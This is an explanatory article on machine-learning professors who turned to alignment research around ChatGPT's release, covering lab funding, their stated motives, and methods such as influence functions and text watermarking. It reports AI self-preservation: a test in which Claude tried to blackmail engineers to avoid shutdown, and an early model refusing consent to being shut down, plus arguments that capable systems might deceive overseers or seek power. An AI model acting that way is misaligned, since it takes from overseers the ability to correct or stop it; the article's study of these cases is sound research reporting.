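# Machine-learning professors who turned to alignment research after ChatGPT, and the university safety groups they founded

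## What does it mean for a professor's lab to turn to alignment?

In the early 2020s, mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several established professors moved much or all of their research to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They include Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse in Toronto, Sam Bowman at New York University, and Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin. Some of them founded safety research groups at their universities. Universities, private funders and governments also set up larger centers.

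When a professor changes research subject, others in the lab may or may not follow. How that works depends on the way universities organize and fund research.

### How a university lab works

A machine-learning lab usually consists of one professor, some doctoral students and perhaps a few postdocs (researchers in temporary posts who already have a doctorate). The professor, known as the students' advisor, leads the lab, raises its money and supervises the theses. Over the years a lab builds up a research program, meaning a set of connected questions, methods, grants and student projects.

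Students depend on their advisor for money as well as guidance. According to University of Virginia slides on graduate school, a professor must agree to take the student on, and then pays the tuition, health insurance and stipend out of grant money. Outside fellowships are relatively rare. At Georgia Tech, a student who wants to transfer into the machine-learning doctorate must first find a professor who will commit to at least a year of funding and become the thesis advisor. According to the University of Toronto's *Funding, Tuition Fees, and Awards*, however, computer science students there live on a mixture of research and teaching assistantships, so the advisor's grants need not cover everything.

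An advisor who turned to safety in 2023 would normally have had several students partway through theses on something else, because a doctorate takes years. The University of Toronto's *Doctor of Philosophy (PhD)* sets the length of the computer science doctorate at four years after a master's degree, or five for students who enter straight from a bachelor's. It tends to take longer in the US, where the median for 2024 graduates was 5.7 years from the start of the program, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. At that pace, a student who started in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT's release, would finish in the spring of 2028.

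Grants also constrain what a lab can work on. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US funder of academic computer science, typically awards money for a stated project. Under the rules in NSF's *Award Administration*, a professor needs the agency's prior approval to change the project's objectives or scope. Within that limit, NSF wants professors to feel free to follow interesting leads and try other methods. But someone with a grant for faster image recognition can't spend it on studying whether chatbots deceive people without that approval. A professor who will be away from the project for more than three months, or who will cut the time spent on it by a quarter or more, also needs NSF's approval, and NSF can end the award if the project would suffer.

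Canada, where Bengio, Duvenaud and Grosse work, has a more permissive kind of grant. The Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) funds ongoing programs of research, typically for five years at a time. According to NSERC's *Discovery Grants program (individual)*, grant holders may take up new research interests that their application didn't mention, as long as the work stays within the natural sciences and engineering. But NSERC does not intend these grants to cover a program's full costs, and a lab that also relies on project grants still has to finish or renegotiate them.

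Tenure protects the professor's job but not the lab's budget. In *Tenure*, the American Association of University Professors defines it as an indefinite appointment that a university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency. A tenured professor can drop a successful subject for an unfashionable one and keep the salary, but the lab still needs funding for students' stipends. The association says only about 21 percent of the academic workforce is tenured.

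Professors can also take temporary leave. Under MIT's *7.5 Leaves of Absence and Faculty Teaching Relief*, a tenured professor can normally expect a sabbatical after six years of full-time service, either half a year on full salary or a full year on half salary. MIT also grants unpaid professional leave, normally for up to one academic year, which a dean can extend to two. Longer leave requires extraordinary circumstances and the provost's approval. A professor can use such leave to try a new field or a job outside the university and then return to the old post, which also makes the trial easy to abandon.

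### Alignment, interpretability and evaluations

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers and users intend. One problem is that companies train chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly, so a model may learn to give pleasing answers even when they are false. On the *Research* page of his website, Bengio lists this practice among the causes of misaligned behavior, along with training models to imitate people. He proposes an alternative, the Scientist AI, which researchers would train only to understand, explain and predict. Alignment research includes working out whether anyone can build such a system and whether it would be safe.

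Interpretability is research on working out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A network takes in a list of numbers, transforms them many times, and puts out other numbers. During training, a computer adjusts millions or billions of internal settings until the outputs are good. Anyone with access to the network can read those settings, but they explain very little on their own, so researchers look for the procedure they carry out. For example, in a 2025 paper listed in ML Anthology's *Tegmark, Max*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark report that language models add two numbers using trigonometry, a method no programmer had given them.

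Researchers use evaluations to judge risk by testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Fortune (2026) recounted a well-known case in which the AI company Anthropic tested its Claude model in invented scenarios, and in some of them the model tried to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to stop them from shutting it down. A test like this can show that the behavior occurs without explaining why. An interpretability researcher might look for the computation that produced the threat, while an alignment researcher might look for a way to train the model not to make it. The three areas overlap a good deal, and many safety researchers work in more than one.

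### Three tests for a pivot

A pivot is a lasting change in the main subject of an established professor's research. The word "lasting" matters, because many professors commented on AI risk after ChatGPT, and a comment costs a lab nothing. To count as a pivot, a case has to pass three tests:

1. The professor had an established record in another subject.
2. The professor publicly announced a change, or the main topic of the research visibly changed.
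3. New students or new projects followed in the new area.

Bengio is a clear case. He began research in 1986, and his past work covers recurrent networks, early neural language models, and the attention mechanisms that today's language models rely on. On his website he dates his pivot to the beginning of 2023 and describes it as a move away from machine learning that aims to make AI more capable. He has since started a nonprofit for safety research, as he explained in *Introducing LawZero*. Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025) put the nonprofit's initial backing at roughly $30 million. He passes the third test on projects alone, because he is hiring research scientists and engineers for the new work but takes no new students, as he wants to shrink an already very large group.

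Bengio's earlier career shows why an interest in AI's dangers isn't enough to count as a turn to alignment. In 2017 and 2018, discussions he started with colleagues led to the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI. He also read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of very capable AI. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he followed the argument and was glad somebody was studying safety, but was "quite content to continue on my course", which was to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately. Someone judging by his public activities might have dated his turn to alignment five years too early.

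Even in this case the date is slightly uncertain. In the 2023 essay, Bengio describes a concern that grew gradually over the winter and spring. *Yoshua Bengio to focus on safe applications for AI* (Snyder, 2023) reports that at a public debate in Toronto that June, he said he would "reorient" his research toward applications that were safe or at least not dangerous, in areas such as health care and the environment. He later devoted himself to a different problem, how to make AI itself safe. The beginning of 2023 is probably a better date for his change of mind than for the change in his lab's work.

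Max Tegmark is harder to place. He is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who spent about a quarter of a century mainly on cosmology and quantum information. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. That was a commitment to safety, but his lab's research changed only later. He said in the *Max Tegmark* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from the start of 2021, that he had moved his MIT research from physics to machine learning almost five years earlier, which puts the move at around 2016. He recalled that some colleagues were polite about it but seemed to wonder whether he had lost his mind. By the time of the interview, he said, his research was entirely about "demystifying this black box", and he wanted people to be able to trust AI systems because they understood them.

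Tegmark therefore passes all three tests, but he turned to alignment too early for ChatGPT to have influenced him. His work has since changed again, from projects such as recovering the formulas of physics from data toward studying the inner workings of language models. This is better described as the same kind of research on a new subject than as a second pivot. He is most useful as a comparison, because he shows that a senior scientist could turn to alignment years before chatbots made it respectable.

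### Who falls outside

The definition leaves out professors who were doing safety research before ChatGPT, though ChatGPT may have brought them more money and attention. Russell is the best-known example. He too changed direction, after a long career in other parts of AI, but his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had doctoral students and postdocs by 2017.

It also leaves out professors whom universities hired after 2022 to work on safety. They had no established lab to redirect and no students halfway through a thesis on an old topic, so their careers can't show how a turn affects a lab or its students. They may matter just as much to the growth of the field, and they are better evidence of what universities wanted to hire for.

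A professor can be affiliated with a safety center without having turned their lab to alignment. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* lists among its faculty Emma Pierson, who uses machine learning to study inequality and health care, and Michael Wellman, who has spent 25 years on computational markets and game theory. Neither profile describes a change of main subject. Counting the names on lists like this one would overstate the turn to safety.

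### What evidence exists

No register records when professors change subject, so the evidence comes from several kinds of source, each with its own faults. Homepages are the easiest to find, but professors write them for prospective students and colleagues, often leave them undated, and update them irregularly. MIT's profile page, *Max Tegmark*, still opens with precision cosmology and mentions his main focus, the physics of intelligence, only further down.

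Announcements are dated, but they record only what a professor intended to do. Recollections are the best evidence of motives, though hindsight can distort them. Press reports of recollections also need careful reading. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and he wrote his essay partly to explain that he had never said so.

Grant records give amounts, dates and stated aims, but they are more informative in some countries than in others. A Canadian professor can change topic on an existing Discovery Grant, so the grant's public description may still refer to the old subject for years after the lab has stopped working on it.

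Publication lists are probably the best single check on what a lab does, because they show finished work and the names of the students who did it. But papers appear months or years after the decisions that led to them, and a careless count can include the same paper twice. For example, ML Anthology lists one 2025 interpretability paper by Tegmark and two co-authors both as a workshop paper and as a paper at the main conference where it later appeared.

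The most serious weakness of this evidence is that some turns to alignment are never written down. A professor who lets new students work on alignment without announcing it or renaming the lab is easy to miss, as is one who spent a sabbatical on the subject, published little and went back. The documented cases lean toward famous professors who announced the change publicly and stuck with it. They can show how a particular lab turned, but not what share of professors turned or how many tried and gave up. They may also make the change look easier than it usually is, because professors who had no money for new projects, or whose students didn't want to switch, had more reason to give up and are less likely to be included.

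## Why did these professors turn, and how much did ChatGPT have to do with it?

Two of the best-known professors who turned to alignment, Bowman and Aaronson, had begun to do so before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. They were reacting to earlier systems, above all GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in June 2020 and that could attempt a new task from a few lines of instruction. ChatGPT did help change Bengio's mind, though it took several months.

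### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 |
| October 2021 | Bowman circulates a paper meant to introduce language researchers to AI risk |
| Mid-June 2022 | Aaronson announces a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI |
| Summer 2022 | Bowman begins a leave from NYU, which he spends at Anthropic |
| Probably autumn 2022 | Bowman announces the NYU Alignment Research Group |
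| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Winter and spring 2023 | Bengio changes his mind about how soon AI could become dangerous |
| March 2023 | Bengio signs an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced models |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes the Statement on AI Risk, which Bengio signs |
| June 22, 2023 | Bengio says in public that he will reorient his research |

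Bowman's announcement is the hardest of these to date because his post on NYU's website is undated, but he probably wrote it before ChatGPT's release. He discusses GPT-3 and never mentions ChatGPT. He says he has been spending a sabbatical at Anthropic, which his university homepage says began in summer 2022. He also expects to hire doctoral students in the "upcoming application cycle", and American doctoral programs usually take applications up to about December. On a later homepage, he dates his leadership of the group from 2022. December 2022 is just possible, but a language researcher writing about the dangers of language models that month would surely have mentioned ChatGPT. The group was still active in July 2026, according to NYU (2026).

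The decision behind the post came even earlier. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) told colleagues that their well-meant habit of playing down the field's successes made it harder to prepare for the much larger effects of future systems. When he shared the draft online that October, he said he wanted to introduce language researchers to AI risk because most of those he met at conferences didn't seem to know the arguments. He was also hiring for alignment work at NYU before he left for Anthropic.

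Aaronson's date is firmer, because he announced in *OpenAI!* that he would start at the company the following week, and he added an update to the post on June 18, 2022. But he planned to stay for only one year, keep 30 percent of his time for his quantum computing center, students and postdocs, and then return to quantum computing full time. He had safety projects under way before ChatGPT appeared. He described them to a student club in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, just after what he called the worst disaster in the history of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He evidently meant the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's main funders.

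Bengio turned to safety slowly, after ChatGPT's release. He told TIME that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral", and that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI could surpass people. At the Toronto debate that Snyder reported, he mentioned safe applications, but the longer quotation in infonews.ca's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI* includes another possibility, "working on safety, to prepare and prevent what could happen". So he was already considering safety work but hadn't yet settled on it.

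The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It came too late to explain any of these three decisions, but it may have made the subject easier to raise for professors who were still hesitating.

### The reasons they gave

Bowman worked in natural language processing (NLP), the field that tries to get computers to handle human language. Its researchers measure progress with benchmarks, standard tests for comparing systems, and Bowman helped run some of the best known. In an oral history published by Quanta Magazine (2025), he recalled checking results before they went on a public leaderboard and seeing more and more of the gains come from old or simple ideas tried on a larger scale. Many colleagues assumed that progress much beyond BERT, a Google model from 2018, would need new breakthroughs.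 Bowman came to think that most of the improvement came from scale, and began to wonder where a few more years of scaling would lead.

In his NYU post, Bowman argued that systems had already matched people on most of the benchmarks that the field took seriously in 2018 or 2019. Much of this progress was accidental. GPT-3 turned out to be a good basis for learning from a few examples and for reasoning in written steps, though OpenAI had designed it for neither. He thought another decade or so at the same pace could plausibly produce human-like behavior in most uses of language, reasoning and planning. People would then use such systems to write, carry out and revise plans. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal, so a capable system whose goals differed from its owners' might seek power or deceive them. Bowman thought this danger firmly required only that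 the systems be competent enough and that people be unable to audit or supervise their reasoning reliably.

The early steps rested on results that anyone in the field could check, but he acknowledged that the later ones were forecasts. He wrote that the models of the time lacked the clear picture of their own situation that serious deception tends to require. He found this only partly reassuring, since it also meant that researchers couldn't learn much about the problem from ordinary experiments. Tests such as Anthropic's blackmail scenarios came years later.

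Bowman gave separate reasons for changing subject. He wrote that alignment had "loads of potentially-important open problems that look like NLP research", so people with his training could contribute without starting again. He also thought the area was badly understaffed, estimating that it had a couple of hundred researchers and about 0.1 percent as much funding as the effort to speed AI up. Potts (2023), in *Podcast episode*, asked Bowman, his former doctoral student at Stanford, what he wanted the new group to do. Bowman said he wanted lasting questions that wouldn't disappear as soon as models improved. That motive is as much scientific as moral, and a researcher could share it without expecting a catastrophe.

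Bowman also openly credited effective altruists with drawing his attention to the long-term risks of AI. He had first been in touch with them because one of their organizations had inspired him to give to charities unrelated to AI. He thought the case for taking the risks seriously did not depend on effective altruism.

Aaronson had known the arguments for far longer. He had followed the people who worried about AI risk since about 2005 but kept his distance from them. Even if they were right, he didn't see what anyone could usefully do now about a future system that nobody understood. He told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that a science needs an important problem and also either a clear mathematical theory or experimental data, because either can show researchers that they are wrong. Quantum computing had the mathematics decades before it had interesting experiments,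 while deep learning had huge amounts of data and very little theory. He thought alignment had spent decades with neither, so its practitioners could only reason about an all-powerful being in a way that reminded him of theology.

GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that makes pictures from descriptions, supplied the data. People could misuse them for spam, propaganda or cheating at school, and researchers could test remedies. In his 2022 announcement Aaronson also credited Paul Christiano with laying foundations for a mathematical theory. Christiano had been one of his undergraduates at MIT and had already left quantum computing for AI safety. But Aaronson later told Filan that the field still had no mathematical theory, so his case for joining rests mainly on the data.

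It also assumes that dangerous future models will develop from today's, since otherwise work on today's models wouldn't help with them. Filan suggested that the dangerous systems might be different in kind, for example because they could anticipate their overseers and deceive them. Aaronson replied that deception would probably develop gradually, like other abilities, so researchers would see clumsy attempts first and could learn from them. But he agreed that the problem sounded hopeless if a system that looked harmless suddenly turned out to have been plotting all along.

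Chance also played a part. Readers of Aaronson's blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He answered that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on. He added that he had a terrible record of working on things just because he felt he should. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask if he was serious. Without that message, Aaronson might have kept treating the question as an amusing hypothetical.

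Some critics complained that he had waited until the subject was respectable, and he agreed. He could think of almost no research programs that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science, so he thought it sensible to join a fringe subject only once it had a visible path into the mainstream. He admitted that this reasoning might be self-serving. These admissions make his account more credible and suggest that GPT-3 helped make the field respectable.

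Bengio had held much the same objection as Aaronson. In his 2023 essay, he recalls thinking that human-level AI was so far off that it would probably look quite different from current methods, which made it hard to design safeguards for it. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Over the following months, he moved his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. The possible risks of human-level AI now involved systems that his own field was building. In his later announcement of LawZero, Bengio says he changed scientific direction because private companies were progressing rapidly and nobody knows how to make sure advanced AI will not harm people.

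Aaronson and Bengio both thought safety research premature until working systems convinced them that dangerous AI might grow out of existing methods. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 were enough to change Aaronson's mind before ChatGPT came out, while Bengio needed ChatGPT and some months of reflection. Bowman may have moved first because he had been watching language models improve from close up.

### Concern, usefulness and respectability

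Worry about AI was more common before ChatGPT than the number of pivots suggests. In the summer of 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). According to a passage by Bowman that Bausch (2023) quotes, 36 percent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The wording is broad, and someone worried about automated weapons could have agreed without having heard of alignment. Still, if concern alone were enough to redirect a lab, perhaps a third of the field would have been moving to safety research before ChatGPT. Bowman and Aaronson also had a research question that suited their skills.

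David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who had long worried about human extinction from AI and who initiated the Statement on AI Risk, gives a less flattering account. Looking back in 2026, he says most of the researchers who took up alignment in the early 2020s did so because its methods had become useful, not out of curiosity or fear. Models like GPT-3 could do a great deal, but getting them to do it took specialized skill, so making a model do what its user wanted was suddenly a practical problem with commercial value. Within a few years, Krueger recalls, researchers who had dismissed the alignment problem were treating it as a core technical problem of the field, usually while denying that it threatened human survival.

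He describes a smaller group with a different motive. Starting in 2021, and more often in 2022, he heard from professors at least as experienced as he was, who said they were seriously worried about extinction and asked him what to do. Others only hinted at this worry because the subject was still taboo.

Bowman's interview with Potts shows how both groups' work could come to be called alignment. Bowman said that building a language model has two parts. In the first, developers train it on large amounts of text, and it learns about language and the world. In the second, which he called alignment, they communicate what they want it to do. Potts objected that this described the everyday practice of improving any AI system. Bowman partly agreed, but said that people mostly use the word when they think about future systems, which might be able to do what we want and still not do it. A professor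 who works on the second part may be trying to prevent a disaster or to make a better chatbot, and the two projects can look much the same on a publication list.

Krueger's explanation fits the dates fairly well. He puts the surge of interest in 2020, the year of GPT-3, and ChatGPT then showed how valuable a model that follows instructions could be. Nazneen Rajani told Quanta Magazine that shortly after ChatGPT's release, her manager at the AI company Hugging Face told her it had fired some of its research team. The rest would either build large models or train them to follow instructions, and he recommended that she pick one. Universities could not give professors such an order, but professors could see where the interest and the jobs were going. Grants for safety work, which Bowman's post recommended to interested colleagues, may also have drawn some of them.

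Usefulness doesn't explain well why these three professors turned to alignment. Bowman wrote about catastrophe at length, Aaronson is a theorist who had to ask what his mathematics could contribute, and Bengio was moving away from research that makes AI more capable. But people who have a dramatic change of heart are more likely to write an essay about it than people who notice a promising research topic. Krueger is also judging other people's motives from memory, and colleagues who wanted to talk about extinction had good reason to seek him out. His account is probably better evidence that both groups existed than of their relative sizes.

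### What ChatGPT did to language research

ChatGPT also gave NLP researchers a reason to change direction. Many had spent years on separate tasks, such as answering questions about a text or deciding whether a review was favorable. A single general model could now do many of these tasks well enough to make the specialized research pointless. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that a lot of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. According to Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, researchers were used to losing a single project to a faster competitor, but ChatGPT wiped out entire types of research.

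Some of them had already been through a similar shock with GPT-3. Christopher Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had early access to the model and tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. It seemed to him that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. He called this a career-existential crisis and said it had prepared him for ChatGPT. Most of the field had no such preparation. At one of its main conferences, about a week after ChatGPT's release, Beltagy heard someone ask whether it would be the last NLP conference. A year later, the same conference was full of work on prompting and evaluating language models, according to Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student at Pennsylvania.

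Doctoral students had the most to lose. Callison-Burch noted that tenure helps at such a moment, but students didn't have it, and some formed support groups. Dugan said that students already working on dissertations often had to change direction sharply. Nobody he knew quit, but some stalled or grew cynical. One of Ray Mooney's students at the University of Texas at Austin thought about leaving for industry, and Mooney wasn't sure the student was wrong.

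All this gave language researchers a reason to look for new subjects, and alignment was one that a better model wouldn't obviously make obsolete. Michael, who had been a doctoral student when BERT appeared, said that NLP risked becoming irrelevant if it didn't adapt, and that he was now an alignment researcher. But he and Bowman are the only two of the 19 interviewees who had clearly made safety their main work. The magazine chose its interviewees to tell the story of NLP, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the field turned to safety. Researchers whose old problems had become obsolete also had plenty of other work to choose from. Beltagy helped to build open language models, and Kalika Bali at Microsoft Research India became more interested in making models work across languages and cultures.

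The disruption also can't explain Aaronson's turn to alignment, since chatbots didn't threaten his work in quantum computing, or Bowman's, which began in 2021, before ChatGPT. It probably mattered more for professors who took up evaluations or interpretability in 2023 or later, and for students choosing thesis topics.

### Professors who looked at the same systems and did not turn

Some professors saw no need to leave because they thought their own subject was unfinished. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen told Quanta Magazine that the only reason to be upset was a belief that language was done, and she didn't believe it. *Has It All Been Solved?* (Ignat, Jin and colleagues, 2024), written at a University of Michigan lab for early-career researchers worried about what to study, sets out research questions that large language models had not solved. Models have improved greatly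 since then, so some of those questions may have been solved, but professors who take this view can keep their lab's skills and most of its research program.

Others objected to studying the new models. Rogers argued that finding out whether a company's closed model can do something amounts to testing its product for free. McCoy held that anyone who studies an AI system's abilities should use one whose training data they can inspect, because otherwise they can't distinguish what the system worked out from what it had already seen. These complaints apply to many safety evaluations too. Researchers who want to know how language learning works in general have good reason to avoid closed commercial products, but those who want to know whether such a product is dangerous have to test it.

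Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, disagreed more deeply. She and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a model trained only on the form of language could never learn its meaning, however fluent it became. She later described the shift toward chatbots as a dead end. Bowman set aside whether the models understand anything in a philosophical sense, and asked what they could do and whether anybody could supervise them. His argument for concern would hold even if Bender were right about meaning, because a system doesn't need to understand a plan to carry it out.

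Bender also thought that large language models were already doing harm, and a paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of ever-larger models divided the field. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)*, an essay published the day after the Statement on AI Risk, argued that if the signatories believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should be demanding that companies shut down their data centers. It argued that most of them actually thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, in which case more urgent risks deserved more weight. Bengio and Aaronson had once reasoned in much the same way, but they changed their minds when they came to believe that such an advance might not be needed. Professors who still think one is needed have a coherent reason to work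 on present harms instead.

Yejin Choi of Stanford took the new models seriously and studied their limits. In late 2023 she reported that the then-latest GPT models seemed good at multiplication but became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. The hostile reactions surprised her. She made the limits and capabilities of language models her main subject for 2024, then found she was becoming the person who always said what models couldn't do, and began to think about other problems.

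Personal taste in research also mattered. McCoy worked on AI because he thought it was one of the most useful things he could do with his skills, but said that exploring "interesting corners of grammar and human cognition" would give him the greatest joy. Aaronson still called quantum computing his main intellectual love when he was about to join OpenAI.

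## How did their research change?

Grosse, Aaronson and Tegmark mostly applied methods they already knew to new questions. Bengio's research changed more, because he began designing a different kind of AI system.

### Tracing a model's behavior to its training data

Before he turned to alignment, Grosse studied how neural networks learn. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, or parameters, so that it does better on the training examples. On his homepage, Grosse says he used what he learned about this process to make training faster and to help networks handle new examples. He now applies it to alignment, which he says "seems like the most important thing we can be working on now".

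One of the questions he lists there is how to find the training examples responsible for a surprising behavior. If a chatbot asks its users not to shut it down, it may be repeating something from a novel, or it may have learned something more general about survival. Researchers could in principle remove a suspect passage, train the model again and see whether the behavior changed, but nobody can afford to do that for each of millions of passages. Influence functions, a technique from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the effect without retraining:

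> influence of z on f = −(gradient of f) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of the loss on z)

Here z is a training example, and f is whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular response. The influence is the rate at which f would change if training gave z slightly more weight. When each parameter increases slightly, the gradient of f is how much f changes, and the gradient of the loss on z is how much the model's error on z changes.

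The Hessian measures how sharply the total training loss curves as the parameters move. Extra weight on z can shift the parameters a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but barely shifts them where it curves sharply, because the other training examples hold them in place. Multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian accounts for this. The minus sign is there because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

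Suppose a network has only one parameter. The gradient of the loss on z is −3, so raising the parameter lowers the loss on z, and giving z more weight pushes the parameter up. The Hessian is 4, so the parameter rises by 3/4 for each unit of extra weight. The gradient of f is 2, so f rises by 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. The formula gives the same answer, −(2) × (1/4) × (−3) = 1.5. With 1,000 training examples, each has a weight of only 1/1,000, so adding a second copy of z would raise f by about 0.0015.

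With one parameter, inverting the Hessian just means dividing by 4. The Hessian of a model with many parameters is a table with a row and a column for each one. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the table would have about 2.7 billion trillion entries, making it far too large to store, let alone invert.

Grosse had already worked on this problem for a different purpose. Knowing the curvature also helps in training a network, because it indicates how far to move each parameter at each step. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced a shortcut called K-FAC. It ignores the curvature between different layers of the network. Within each layer, it replaces one huge table with two small ones, which describe how the layer's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs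 and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table would have a trillion entries. The two small tables have a million entries each, and inverting them is enough to invert the approximation to the big one. (Strictly, K-FAC approximates a close relative of the Hessian that still behaves well when training stops early, as it usually does.)

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) calculated influences with a refined version of K-FAC called EK-FAC. Grosse was a visiting researcher at Anthropic at the time, two of his students were joint lead authors, and Bowman was also on the team. The inversion adds substantial computation when the aim is to speed up training, but for influence functions researchers do it only once per model and reuse the result for every question. The standard alternative can take thousands of steps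 per question. In a talk that December, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) recalled that the team first considered EK-FAC a naive baseline, because anything so fast seemed unlikely to be accurate. It turned out to be about as accurate as the standard method. The team used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model anyone had analyzed with influence functions before had 300 million.

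The old work on curvature solved only part of the problem, because the team also needed a gradient for every training passage it considered. Calculating these for the whole training set would have taken as much computation as training the model. They first tried searching only passages that shared words with the response, but this missed some of the most interesting cases, in which the connection was more abstract. Instead they searched about 10 million unfiltered passages and handled around 50 questions at a time, storing a compressed version of each question's gradient.

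In one test, an early version of Claude refused to consent to being shut down, saying it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages merely shared phrases with this answer, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and doesn't want the crew to leave. The next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing came from imitating similar behavior in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning. They analyzed models that were smaller than the assistant and had not been through its later training, so their results suggest where the answer could have come from but can't explain why the assistant gave it.

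Another finding was that passages mentioning the first president of the United States and then George Washington strongly influenced the model's ability to complete "The first President of the United States was", while passages with the same fact in the opposite order had almost no influence. In his talk, Grosse said that another group had since trained GPT-3 on invented facts in one order and tested it on the other, and it did no better than chance. This is good evidence for the method, because the method predicted the effect of real training.

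### How far to trust the results

In their main accuracy check, Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with the effect of training the network a little further on one example while keeping it close to its current state, instead of retraining models. They acknowledged that they had not tested how well this further training approximates the training process they wanted to understand.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and, more fundamentally, the fact that changing a model's parameters doesn't necessarily change its behavior.

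Later work suggests that better approximations help. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Grosse's group used EK-FAC as the starting point for a slower but more accurate calculation. In many settings, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the results of actual retraining, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging over several trained copies of a network often raised this to 0.6. On one type of image network, where EK-FAC alone had reached only 0.25, the combination also reached 0.6. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), a Cambridge study, also found that more accurate curvature estimates consistently gave better influence scores, though only in small networks that recognized handwritten digits. These results address the first of Li and colleagues' complaints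 but not the last.

The most direct test of influence functions on language models was *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026). One of its authors, Anna Rogers, had told Quanta Magazine that she did not think language was done. The researchers trained pairs of small language models, one on the full training text and the other on the same text without any sentences containing a certain grammatical construction or fact. If only the first model learned the construction or fact, the researchers knew which sentences had taught it and could check whether influence functions found them.

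On average they did, but the results varied by construction. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the right construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30 percent, while a simple keyword search scored 100 percent. Many of the sentences that lacked the right construction were still relevant, because a model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee".

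Facts were harder to trace. In models trained on Wikipedia, at most 26 percent of the top results were sentences that mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. Most of the others mentioned only one. K-FAC, from Grosse's earlier work, was the most consistent of the three approximations they tried. A list of influential passages is better treated as leads than as proof of where a behavior came from, at least until someone retrains a model to check.

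According to MATS's *Roger Grosse*, a page for applicants to its AI safety mentoring program, Grosse still works on improving these methods and uses them to study problems such as emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly more generally.

### A watermark and a search for theorems

Aaronson also stayed close to what he knew. He started his doctorate in AI but soon switched to quantum computing, where he worked on computational complexity, the study of how much time and other resources it takes to solve a problem. At OpenAI he applied ideas from theoretical computer science, including cryptography, to the practical problem of telling whether an AI wrote a piece of text.

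A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a program normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Aaronson proposed replacing the random choice with one that only looks random. The program feeds a secret key and the last few tokens into a cryptographic function, which produces a number r between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. It then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token.

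Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the function produces r values of 0.5 and 0.9. The first token scores 0.5^(1/0.7), or about 0.37. The second scores 0.9^(1/0.3), or about 0.70, so the program picks the second, even though the model gave it a lower probability.

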